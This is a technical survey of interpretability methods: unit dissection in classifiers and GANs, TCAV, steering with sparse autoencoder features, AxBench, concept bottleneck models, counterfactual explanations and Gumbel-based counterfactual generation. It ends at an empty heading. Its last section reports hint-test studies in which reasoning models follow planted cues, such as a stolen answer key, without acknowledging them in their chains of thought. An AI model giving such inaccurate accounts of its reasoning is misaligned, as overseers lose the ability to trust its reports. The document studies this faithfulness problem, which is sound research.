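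## Concepts, units and sparse features inside the model

A network computes long lists of unlabelled numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. The methods below try to connect activations to concepts that people recognise, such as trees, stripes or baseball. Researchers can apply these methods to both classifiers and generators because every network has activations. It is harder to show that a concept found this way affects what the model does.

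### Naming units and switching them off

*Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a way to name the units of an image classifier, where a unit is one feature map of a convolutional layer. It uses Broden, which combines images from five existing datasets and has labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and scenes, most of them assigned pixel by pixel. Every pixel also has one of eleven colour names, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Broden has 1,197 classes, according to a longer version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017).

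*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) describes the procedure for a single unit:

1. Run all the Broden images through the classifier and record the unit's activations.
2. Keep only the locations whose activation is in the unit's top 0.5%, and enlarge the resulting mask to the size of the image.
3. Compute the intersection over union between this mask and the outline of each concept.
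4. Label the unit a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

This is a low threshold, since two 100-pixel regions pass if they share only eight pixels ($8/192\approx0.042$). Even a perfect score would show only that the unit is active where there are trees, not that the classifier uses it.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) applied the procedure to generative adversarial networks (GANs) in *GAN Dissection*. A GAN's generator turns a random vector into an image and learns from a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. Newly generated images come without outlines of the objects in them, so Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model that recognises 336 object classes as well as parts and materials. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with a score of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, shape and viewpoint. People who examined the 512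 units in a layer of another generator agreed on a name for 201 of them. The automatic procedure gave a confident label to 154 of those, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels.

The layer's activations determine the picture, so they must contain information about any tree in it. That does not reveal which units produce the tree, since a unit could be active around trees because it draws the sky behind them. To find out, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units $U$ to zero, forced the same units to a high constant value, and compared the two resulting pictures:

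$$\delta_{U\to c}=\mathbb E\big[s_c(x_{\text{on}})\big]-\mathbb E\big[s_c(x_{\text{off}})\big]$$

Here $s_c$ marks the locations where the segmentation model finds class $c$. If trees cover 15% of the tested locations with the units on and 3% with them off, the effect is 12 percentage points. The paper also divides the effect by how common the class is. The two images start from the same random vector and differ only in the forced units, so the units must have caused the difference. Network dissection can't provide this causal evidence because it involves observing units without changing them. Researchers have switched off units in classifiers too, but there they measure the change in a class score or in accuracy, whereas in a generator they can check whether the object itself disappears.

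Objects usually depend on several units, and there are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units from 512. Bau and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to learn how strongly to intervene on each unit, with a penalty that keeps most interventions small. Switching off the 20 units they found for people, curtains or windows removed most of those objects from pictures of conference rooms. Switching off the units for tables and chairs shrank these objects but rarely removed them, and windows in bedrooms were just as persistent. The researchers suspect that the generator has learned to produce these objects as required parts of the scene. Forcing door units on also had effects that depended on context. It added doors to buildings, in a matching size and style, but never to the sky.

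In about ten minutes, a person could also pick out 20 units associated with visible flaws. Switching them off improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The test used images in which the faulty units were especially active, so the improvement in ordinary images would be smaller.

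### Concepts as directions

A concept need not have a unit of its own. It may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many units. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) to measure how much a classifier's output depends on such a direction. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, records the activations of one layer for both sets, and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector $v_C$ is perpendicular to the boundary and points towards the stripes. For a zebra picture $x$ with activations $f(x)$, the sensitivity of the class score $h_k$ to the concept is

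$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v_C$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k}=\frac{\big|\{x\in X_k:\ S_{C,k}(x)>0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

If the gradient is (2, −1) and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is $1.2-0.8=0.4$, so this picture counts as positive. A picture with a sensitivity of 0.001 would count just as much, because the score ignores the size of the effect. The method can find a direction for almost any two sets of pictures, so the analyst repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones and checks that the real concept gives a significantly different score.

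For a language model, $h_k$ can be the log probability of a fixed text, which also works for Shapley values. The score then measures how often a small step towards "formal language" would make the original texts more likely.

Steering takes a large step instead, and the model writes new text. An analyst can obtain a direction by averaging the activations of texts that contain a concept and subtracting the average for texts that do not:

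$$w=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h-\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h,\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha w$$

This is the difference-in-means method. The factor $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. If it is too small, the output doesn't visibly change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Steering intervenes on the model, like switching units on in a GAN. Success shows that the direction can produce the concept, but not that the model relies on that direction without the intervention.

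### Letting an autoencoder find the concepts

TCAV and difference-in-means can only test concepts that the analyst has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without being given any. The idea behind it is that a language model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a much longer vector $z$ in which few entries are active, and then reconstructs $x$ from it:

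$$z=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_0$$

The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second counts the active features. In the version Google DeepMind published for its Gemma 2 models, $\sigma$ keeps a value if it reaches a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used autoencoders from this collection with 131,000 features, of which only about ten are active at a time. For each feature $f$, the row $d_f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction in the model's activations.

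The objective has no term for classes or tokens, so the procedure works on any network. It also has no term for meaning or the model's output, so a feature can be learned because it helps reconstruction, even if it matches no human concept and the model makes little use of it. Another language model usually names the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is most active and describing what they have in common.

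To steer with a feature, an analyst sets its activation to a chosen value $\alpha$, decodes, and adds back the part of $x$ that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, the result is simply

$$x+(\alpha-z_f)\,d_f$$

so this too adds a multiple of one direction to the activations. The difference from difference-in-means lies in where the direction comes from. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a feature of this kind to make a model bring the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers.

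Sparse autoencoders have also been applied to image models. Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained them on vision transformers, then changed individual features to test whether predictions changed as their interpretation implied. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) trained them on activations from many denoising steps of a diffusion model and blocked the features linked to unwanted content, such as nudity. An analyst of a diffusion model has to decide when to intervene as well as on which feature, and the question of timing does not arise in a classifier that runs once.

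### AxBench

By 2024 there were many striking examples of steering with sparse features but few comparisons with simpler methods. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a large comparison on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. Wu, Arora and colleagues took 500 concepts per layer from the published labels of sparse features and had GPT-4o mini write texts containing each concept. They gave every supervised method 144 labelled examples per concept.

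The detection task was to distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. Some texts without it were deliberately hard, using a related word in another sense. The metric, AUROC, is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without, so guessing gives 0.5. In the steering task, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give $3/(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+1)=1.5$, and a single 0 makes the score 0. The table shows averages over the four layers.

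| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse feature, chosen with the training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept for both tasks. The linear probe is a classifier trained on activations, like the one used to compute a TCAV vector.

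Much of the failure in detection came from the automatic labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. When they ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated the training texts, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counts words did almost as well, so the task was fairly easy and sparse features added little.

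Choosing features with the training data did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but had one of the worst steering scores. A probe may give weight to activations that only help it cancel out noise, just as an image classifier may use the brightness of the background. Adding those activations back in does not produce the concept. A TCAV vector that separates stripes from other pictures could have the same defect, so good separation does not prove that the vector represents stripes inside the model.

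Prompting steered the models best, but as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, developers train these models to follow prompts. Prompting also does not explain the activations. Its better performance is evidence against sparse features as a means of control. For explanation, it matters more whether changing a feature has the effect we would expect from its label, and in AxBench it usually did not.

### Choosing and labelling features better

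Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench chose the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to patterns in the input, while others mainly affect the output, and few do both. To tell them apart, Arad and colleagues first project a feature's direction onto the vocabulary, which gives the 20 tokens it should promote. They then give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature. The output score measures how much this raises the best-ranked of the 20 tokens:

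$$S_{\text{out}}=P_{\text{steered}}-P_{\text{original}},\qquad P=\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. One feature that was active on the word "primary" had an output score of almost zero. At high strength it made the model repeat "school", as though the preceding word had been "primary". A feature for hair scored 0.81 and produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

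Arad and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. Their steering scores at the two layers were 0.546 and 0.470, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but their own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the score by 86% at one layer and 21% at the other. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unfiltered scores were higher than AxBench's. The filter also drops every concept whose feature fails, while the scores for prompting cover all 500 concepts.

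Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and tested how well this share predicted each tag. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs that passed further filters, including a low threshold on the output score. For several sites, steering Gemma-2-9B with these labels was about as effective as LoRA had been in AxBench, though still worse than prompting.

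Unlike Arad and colleagues, they found that the output score made only a modest difference. Features whose activity matched a topic usually produced that topic when amplified, even if nobody had first checked their effect on the output. This is good evidence that some sparse features both represent a concept and can make the model produce it. But the method starts from the best matches in the data, and common one-word topics are easier than many of AxBench's concepts, so the results give little evidence about whether an autoencoder will have a feature for a concept that someone needs.

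Later work confirms that selection is difficult. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best for steering. One reason may be that autoencoders often split a concept among several features. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of selected features that did not respond at any strength tried ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) optimises many features at once instead of choosing one. It steered answers towards six levels of a scheme for classifying learning goals and had the best score on five. At the "evaluate" level, however, it scored 1.399, compared with 1.389 for the same kind of optimisation without sparse features, so sparsity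 contributed little there. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark also found sparse features no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables a model computes with.

Methods that learn a direction for each concept have continued to improve. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the direction and its strength together, and added the resulting vector to only four tokens of the prompt instead of every token. They also measured how steering affected the model's score on a short test of school mathematics. The table gives the AxBench steering score first and the percentage of correct mathematics answers second.

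| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – / 79.0 | – / 93.0 | – / 97.0 |
| Prompting | 0.698 / 61.0 | 1.075 / 88.6 | 1.060 / 93.4 |
| Learned vector, every token | 0.769 / 5.6 | 0.886 / 4.2 | 0.982 / 6.9 |
| Learned vector, four prompt tokens | 0.803 / 50.3 | 0.905 / 66.8 | 1.102 / 79.2 |

The four-token version beat prompting on two of the three models, so AxBench's original conclusion about steering no longer holds in general. Adding a vector to every token almost destroyed the models' ability to solve the mathematics problems, and AxBench's score largely misses this harm. A vector that does so much damage is a poor guide to how the model normally represents a concept. Learned vectors are trained to produce the concept, so their success does not show that the model was already using that direction. Sparse features at least come from the model's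 ordinary activations.

### Building the concepts into the model

The methods so far look for concepts in a finished model. Koh and colleagues proposed the opposite approach in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The network first predicts concepts that people have chosen and then computes the label from these predictions alone. In the joint version, training minimises

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

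where $g$ predicts the concepts $c_j$ from the input and $f$ predicts the label $y$ from the concepts. A model that identifies birds might predict wing colour and beak shape, and then the species. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct that entry and see how the answer changes.

In a concept bottleneck model, the input can affect the label only through the concept scores. No sparse autoencoder offers this guarantee, but it is weakened by leakage, because a score of 0.73 for "black wings" can also carry information about other things. Later studies found such leakage. The bottleneck models did as well as ordinary networks on knee X-rays but made somewhat more errors on birds, especially when the researchers trained the two stages separately.

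Generating an output takes far more information than labelling one. A few dozen concepts may identify a bird, but they cannot specify every feather in a picture of it or determine the next word of a story. Generative versions of concept bottleneck models therefore add a second channel for what the concepts leave out. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail and colleagues, 2024) inserts a concept layer into GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models, with a loss that pushes the two channels to hold different information. It reports that setting the concepts steered the output better than the alternatives tested. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun and colleagues) also combines named concepts with unnamed neurons for text generation. When the model was used as a classifier, its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary classifiers.

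The second channel preserves quality but removes the original guarantee. If the concept "negative review" is off and the text still includes a complaint about the broken lift, the complaint may have come through the unnamed neurons. A developer could measure this by holding the concepts fixed, changing the other channel's contents and checking how often the supposedly controlled attribute changes. Forcing everything through named concepts would restore the guarantee, but only for outputs simple enough for those concepts to describe. Sun and colleagues' generation experiments used broad concepts such as sentiment and news topic, so they do not establish how much a bottleneck would degrade a general-purpose language model.

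### Whether different models share features

Network dissection, TCAV and sparse autoencoders all work on generators, so the procedures transfer. This does not show that they find the same features in different models. Someone who assumes they do might check a label on a classifier and then rely on it in a generator.

GAN dissection gives some reason for doubt. The units that Bau and colleagues found depended on what the generator had learned to draw, with units for stoves in a kitchen generator and for seats in a conference-room generator. Small changes to training also mattered. Giving the discriminator statistics about whole batches of images raised the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit by more than 40%, even with the same training images. There is also reason to expect classifiers and generators to differ, because a classifier that recognises dining rooms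 can discard the colour of the table, but a generator has to represent it to draw the table.

A more basic problem with sparse autoencoders is that the features they learn depend on their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from one model, changing only those weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They conclude that the features are a useful way to break down the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

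Other studies do find common structure. Lan and colleagues (2024) trained separate autoencoders on different language models, paired features that were active on the same words, and found that the relations among the features were similar across models. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) trained a single autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of several vision models and found features that worked for all of them. However, joint training encourages sharing, so it may understate how much the models differ. Surkov and colleagues showed that features learned on SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, also work on the slower SDXL model. This is useful in practice, but developers made SDXL Turbo from SDXL, so the two were bound to have much in common.

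These findings are compatible because two models can organise concepts in similar ways even if autoencoders divide those concepts into different features each time. But the result on random starting weights affects how to interpret any comparison. Suppose two autoencoders trained on the same image classifier share only 30% of their features. If 25% of the classifier's features have a match in an image generator, that is almost as high as the overlap between two autoencoders trained on one model. A fair comparison would report both numbers, along with the overlap for networks with random weights, where sparse autoencoders can also find features that seem interpretable. It would then change the matched features in both models and compare the effects, since features that are active on the same pictures of dogs may affect the two models differently.

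## Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Unlike an attribution score, it is a claim that anyone with access to the model can check by running the model on the changed input.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, illustrate the idea with a bank that refuses a loan to a customer who earns £30,000. The explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the customer had earned £45,000. Many other changes might also have led to approval, so the method looks for the smallest one. In its usual form, the search minimises a sum of two terms:

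$$\min_{x'}\ \ell\big(f(x'),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the changed one and $y'$ the desired output. The loss $\ell$ is large if the classifier $f$ does not return $y'$ for $x'$, $d$ measures the size of the change, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between $\ell$ and $d$. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues) reviews methods that use image generators to keep $x'$ realistic. These methods still explain a classifier, which is a different task from explaining a generative model.

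The result depends heavily on the choice of $d$. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, then looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the smallest change for one student raised an earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, far above the usual maximum of 4. They then divided the absolute change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies in the data, and added up the results. With this distance, the smallest change for the same student raised only the entrance exam score, from 18.3 to 34.9. For two of the five students, the smallest change included switching their race from black to white, which exposed a bias in the network.

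### Why a generator has no obvious flip

A loan decision has two possible values, so it is clear when it has flipped. This is less clear for generated text. Suppose someone edits a hotel review and the language model now writes "the elevator did not work" instead of "the lift was out of order", which means the same thing. If any difference counts as a flip, moving a comma in the review may be enough to produce one. If only a contradiction counts, a summary that leaves out the lift is not a flip. Images have the same problem, since turning a dog to face the other way changes thousands of pixels but the image still shows a dog.

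A second difficulty is that sampling makes a language model's summaries vary from run to run, even when the input is unchanged. One different output after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the difference, whereas one run is enough to confirm the bank's counterfactual.

### Searching for an edit that changes the answer

Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, deal with the first difficulty by letting the user define which differences count. For a prompt $x_0$ and a language model $M$, their method solves

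$$\min_x\ d(x_0,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g\big(x_0,\,M(x_0),\,M(x)\big)\ge\delta$$

where $d$ counts the replacements made in the prompt, $g$ scores the difference between the two responses, and $\delta$ is the threshold for a flip. One version of $g$ uses a separate model to estimate how likely it is that the new response contradicts the old one. Another uses a model trained to predict how helpful a response is, and measures how much less preferable the new response is.

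The simpler of their two algorithms splits the prompt into pieces, blanks out each piece in turn, has a second model fill the gap, and runs $M$ on every altered prompt. If no response reaches the threshold, it keeps the best edit and repeats the process on the remaining pieces. This can take 210 calls to $M$ for a prompt of 20 pieces and over 20,000 for a prompt of 200. The main algorithm, CELL, divides a fixed budget of calls between new edits of the original prompt and further edits of prompts that have scored well.

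In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answer to a question about right-wing conservatism was that political trends are complex. Without "right-wing", the same question got the opposite answer. Across 500 prompts on moral questions, CELL found a less preferable response for 88% to 95% and a contradiction for only 58% to 79%, depending on the model and the size of the pieces. The edits amounted to 16% to 32% of the prompt's length in words.

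Luss and colleagues also compared CELL with asking a language model to rewrite the prompt so that it would elicit a contradictory response. At various sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make sampling more random), responses to CELL's edited prompts contradicted the original response in 75% to 85% of cases, compared with 12% to 15% for the language model's rewrites. The comparison favours CELL because it tries many edits and checks each one with a contradiction model, while the language model gets one attempt. The evaluation also relied on a model to detect contradictions, and that model may make the same mistakes as the one that guided CELL's search.

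CELL does not solve the sampling problem, and its search may make it worse. Suppose 2% of responses to the unedited prompt would contradict the original response by chance. A search that tries 50 edits with no real effect would still find at least one contradiction with probability $1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64$. To rule this out, a researcher could run the original and edited prompts many times each and compare how often they produce the contradictory answer.

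### Holding the sampling noise fixed

Two groups independently proposed a way to remove chance from the comparison. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, and Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, separate the model's probabilities from the random numbers that pick each token. At position $t$, the sampler chooses

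$$y_t=\arg\max_w\big(\log p_t(w)+u_t(w)\big)$$

The noise $u_t(w)$ is drawn separately for each token $w$ in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, for which $P(u\le a)=\exp(-e^{-a})$. This procedure, called the Gumbel-max trick, selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. Once the noise is fixed, the prompt and the model determine the whole text, so an analyst can change either one, reuse the noise and see what the model would have written.

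The table works through one choice among three tokens, before and after an intervention that changes their probabilities.

| | Token one | Token two | Token three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Probability before | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Log probability plus noise | −0.59 | −0.20 | −1.41 |
| Probability after | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Log probability plus noise | −0.26 | −0.61 | −2.10 |

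Before the intervention, the sampler selects token two because it has the highest total. Afterwards, with the same noise, it selects token one. Token three could not have replaced token two, whatever the noise, because token three's probability halved while token two's fell by only a third. This property, called counterfactual stability, means that the choice can switch only to a token whose probability has risen relative to that of the original choice.

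Chatzi and colleagues reproduce the noise by saving the random number generator's state at each step and restoring it. Setting the same random seed is not enough, because continuing from an edited output means supplying its first part as input, and the random numbers then no longer line up with the original positions.

Ravfogel and colleagues can start from a text whose noise nobody saved. For each position they infer noise that is consistent with the token in the text:

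1. Draw the winning total, meaning the log probability plus noise of the observed token.
2. Draw a total for every other token, with the condition that none exceeds the winner's.
3. Subtract the log probabilities, which leaves the noise.

An observed text is compatible with many sets of noise, so this gives a distribution of counterfactual texts. If an analyst knows only that the sampler chose token two in the example, token two survives the intervention with probability

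$$\frac{1}{0.3}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac{0.7}{0.2}+\frac{0.2}{0.3}}\approx0.65$$

and token one replaces it with probability 0.35. The two fractions in the denominator are the odds of tokens one and three against token two, before or after the intervention, whichever are higher.

Fixed noise would also help a search like CELL's, because an edit that left the model's probabilities unchanged would reproduce the original response exactly and so could not produce a contradiction by chance. However, the construction requires access to the model's probabilities and control over its sampler, whereas CELL requires only text.

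### Experiments with fixed noise

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure and loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the original sampling noise. The new story followed the old one through the search for the island, but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. Deleting "trusty" before "ship" changed only the story's final words.

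They also replaced a random token in each of 2,000 answers, twice per answer, and regenerated what followed. For both Llama and Ministral-8B-Instruct, the new text was closer to the original when they reused the noise than when they drew fresh noise. But once the new text gains or loses a word, noise from one point in the sentence is applied to another, so reusing it is little better than drawing fresh noise.

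In a third experiment, the two models invented census records for 114 and 158 people, and the researchers changed each person's sex or race. In Llama's records, the median income of men and women was identical. Yet most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. In Ministral's records, the occupations of Asian Americans shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities when the researchers changed their race to Black. The records came from only three prompts per model, so the results are better evidence that the method can reveal such patterns than of how strong the biases are.

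Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt, to test whether techniques for altering one behaviour leave others unchanged. One technique was MEMIT, which edits single facts in a model's weights. They used it to make GPT2-XL, now a very old model, place the Louvre in Rome and the natural habitat of koalas in New Zealand. They then took 500 continuations of Wikipedia openings and generated the counterfactual for each. These texts were unrelated to the edits, so a perfectly targeted edit would have left them unchanged.

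MEMIT was the most precise of the techniques tested, with an edit distance of 10% to 15% between the original and counterfactual texts. Steering and instruction tuning changed more of the text. In five randomly chosen examples for the koala edit, four counterfactual texts were identical to the originals, but in the fifth, a moth's range changed from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy.

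The researchers also examined 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactuals placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. The second figure should not be read as the rate at which the edited model places the Louvre in Paris, because the inferred noise favours the original wording, just as token two survived in 65% of cases although its new probability was only 0.2. In addition, three of the 13 prompts used to generate the sentences already contained the word "Paris".

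Other details changed along with the city. In one sentence, the museum's founder changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian, and its founding date from 1308 to 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues describe such changes as side effects of the edit or spurious associations in the model. But some may be needed to keep the text coherent, since a museum in medieval Rome is more likely to have been founded by a pope. Edit distance counts both kinds of change equally.

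### Whether the assumed noise is the right noise

A more basic objection is that a model's output probabilities do not determine its counterfactuals. Different samplers can produce the same probabilities before and after an intervention but imply different counterfactual outcomes in a particular case. Inverse transform sampling, for example, lines up the tokens on a scale from 0 to 1, gives each a segment as long as its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. The next table applies this method to the three-token example, given that the sampler originally chose token two.

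| Sampler | Stays at two | Switches to one | Switches to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Inverse transform, order one, two, three | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Inverse transform, order one, three, two | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

All three samplers choose the tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the intervention and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after it, so no experiment that observes only those frequencies could distinguish them. With the last ordering, token three replaces token two in a third of the cases where token two was originally chosen, even though token three's probability has halved. When Chatzi and colleagues used inverse transform sampling on Llama, the counterfactual texts were less similar to the originals than with Gumbel noise, but more similar than with fresh noise.

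Both groups defend the Gumbel construction by pointing to its stability, which rules out odd results like the one in the last row. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that if the sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to each token's score and picks the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities when there are more than two tokens. This sampler design comes from Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, and they acknowledge that they adopt it mainly because of precedent. Other constructions are also stable, and Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

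For a system in operation, the question has an answer because the sampler is a specific piece of software. If that software uses the Gumbel-max trick and saves its noise, the counterfactual is a fact about the program. If it uses another sampler, the Gumbel-max counterfactual describes a different program from the one that ran.

Claims about averages are safer than claims about single cases. The average change in income when Llama's fictional men become women is the same under any sampler that reproduces the model's probabilities, so a researcher could estimate it with fresh noise and enough samples. But the share of men whose income would have stayed exactly the same and the edit distance that Ravfogel and colleagues use to measure side effects both depend on the noise model. Researchers who report such figures should recompute them with at least one other sampler.

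## Explanations that the model writes itself

If a user asks why a hotel summary mentions the broken lift, a language model may reply that guests with heavy luggage need to know. An ordinary classifier cannot give such a reason, so early versions of this method used text generators as classifiers. Palikhe and colleagues list WT5, a version of the language model T5 trained to write a short justification with each label. Current language models write such justifications on request.

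The reply about luggage is a post-hoc explanation. The model produces an answer $y$ to the input $x$, and then a reason $e$ given both:

$$y\sim p(y\mid x),\qquad e\sim p(e\mid x,y)$$

The answer already exists when the model writes the reason, so the reason cannot have influenced it. At best, it accurately describes a computation that is over. A chain of thought $c$ comes before the answer, usually as a series of steps:

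$$c\sim p(c\mid x),\qquad y\sim p(y\mid x,c)$$

Text that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers rarely know what caused a model's answer, so a common test of faithfulness adds a known cause to the prompt and checks whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, using cues such as an answer that an expert supposedly favoured. They found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought (as recounted in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

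Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice exam and science questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Keep the case if the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Have another language model judge whether the chain relies on the hint.

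Hints in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the judge found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Young's second procedure searched the chains for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three judges. The table gives the percentage of acknowledged hints under each procedure.

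| Hint | Cases | Single judge | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The two procedures' results differ most on the professor hint. The phrase search counts any reference to the professor's view, while the single judge had to decide whether the argument depended on it. If a model writes "the professor thinks B, but let me check" and then argues for B, the phrase search counts it, but the judge may not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the difference may come from more explicit hints, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model. Rates from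 different hint studies are therefore not comparable.

Young also searched the chains and the final answers separately for keywords, which appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of the chain. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer gets a much less complete explanation.

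The usual hint test does not check whether a model also cites the hint when it made no difference. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) added this check. They showed models online posts about personal conflicts, along with the user's opinion about who was at fault, and asked them to explain their verdicts. A version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to explain itself cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had changed the verdict and 82% of the cases where it had not. The usual test would have reported only the 84%. Qwen3.5-397B, which had not been given this training, cited hints on exam questions in 38% of the cases where they mattered and 3% of the cases where they did not, so when it did mention a hint, the hint had usually mattered.

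Sampling complicates hint tests too. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that both explanations and answers can vary between identical runs. An answer may also switch to the hinted option by chance, and then the model is right not to mention the hint. Young reduced this risk by having the models always choose the most likely token, but any added text can still change the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

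### Cutting and altering the chain

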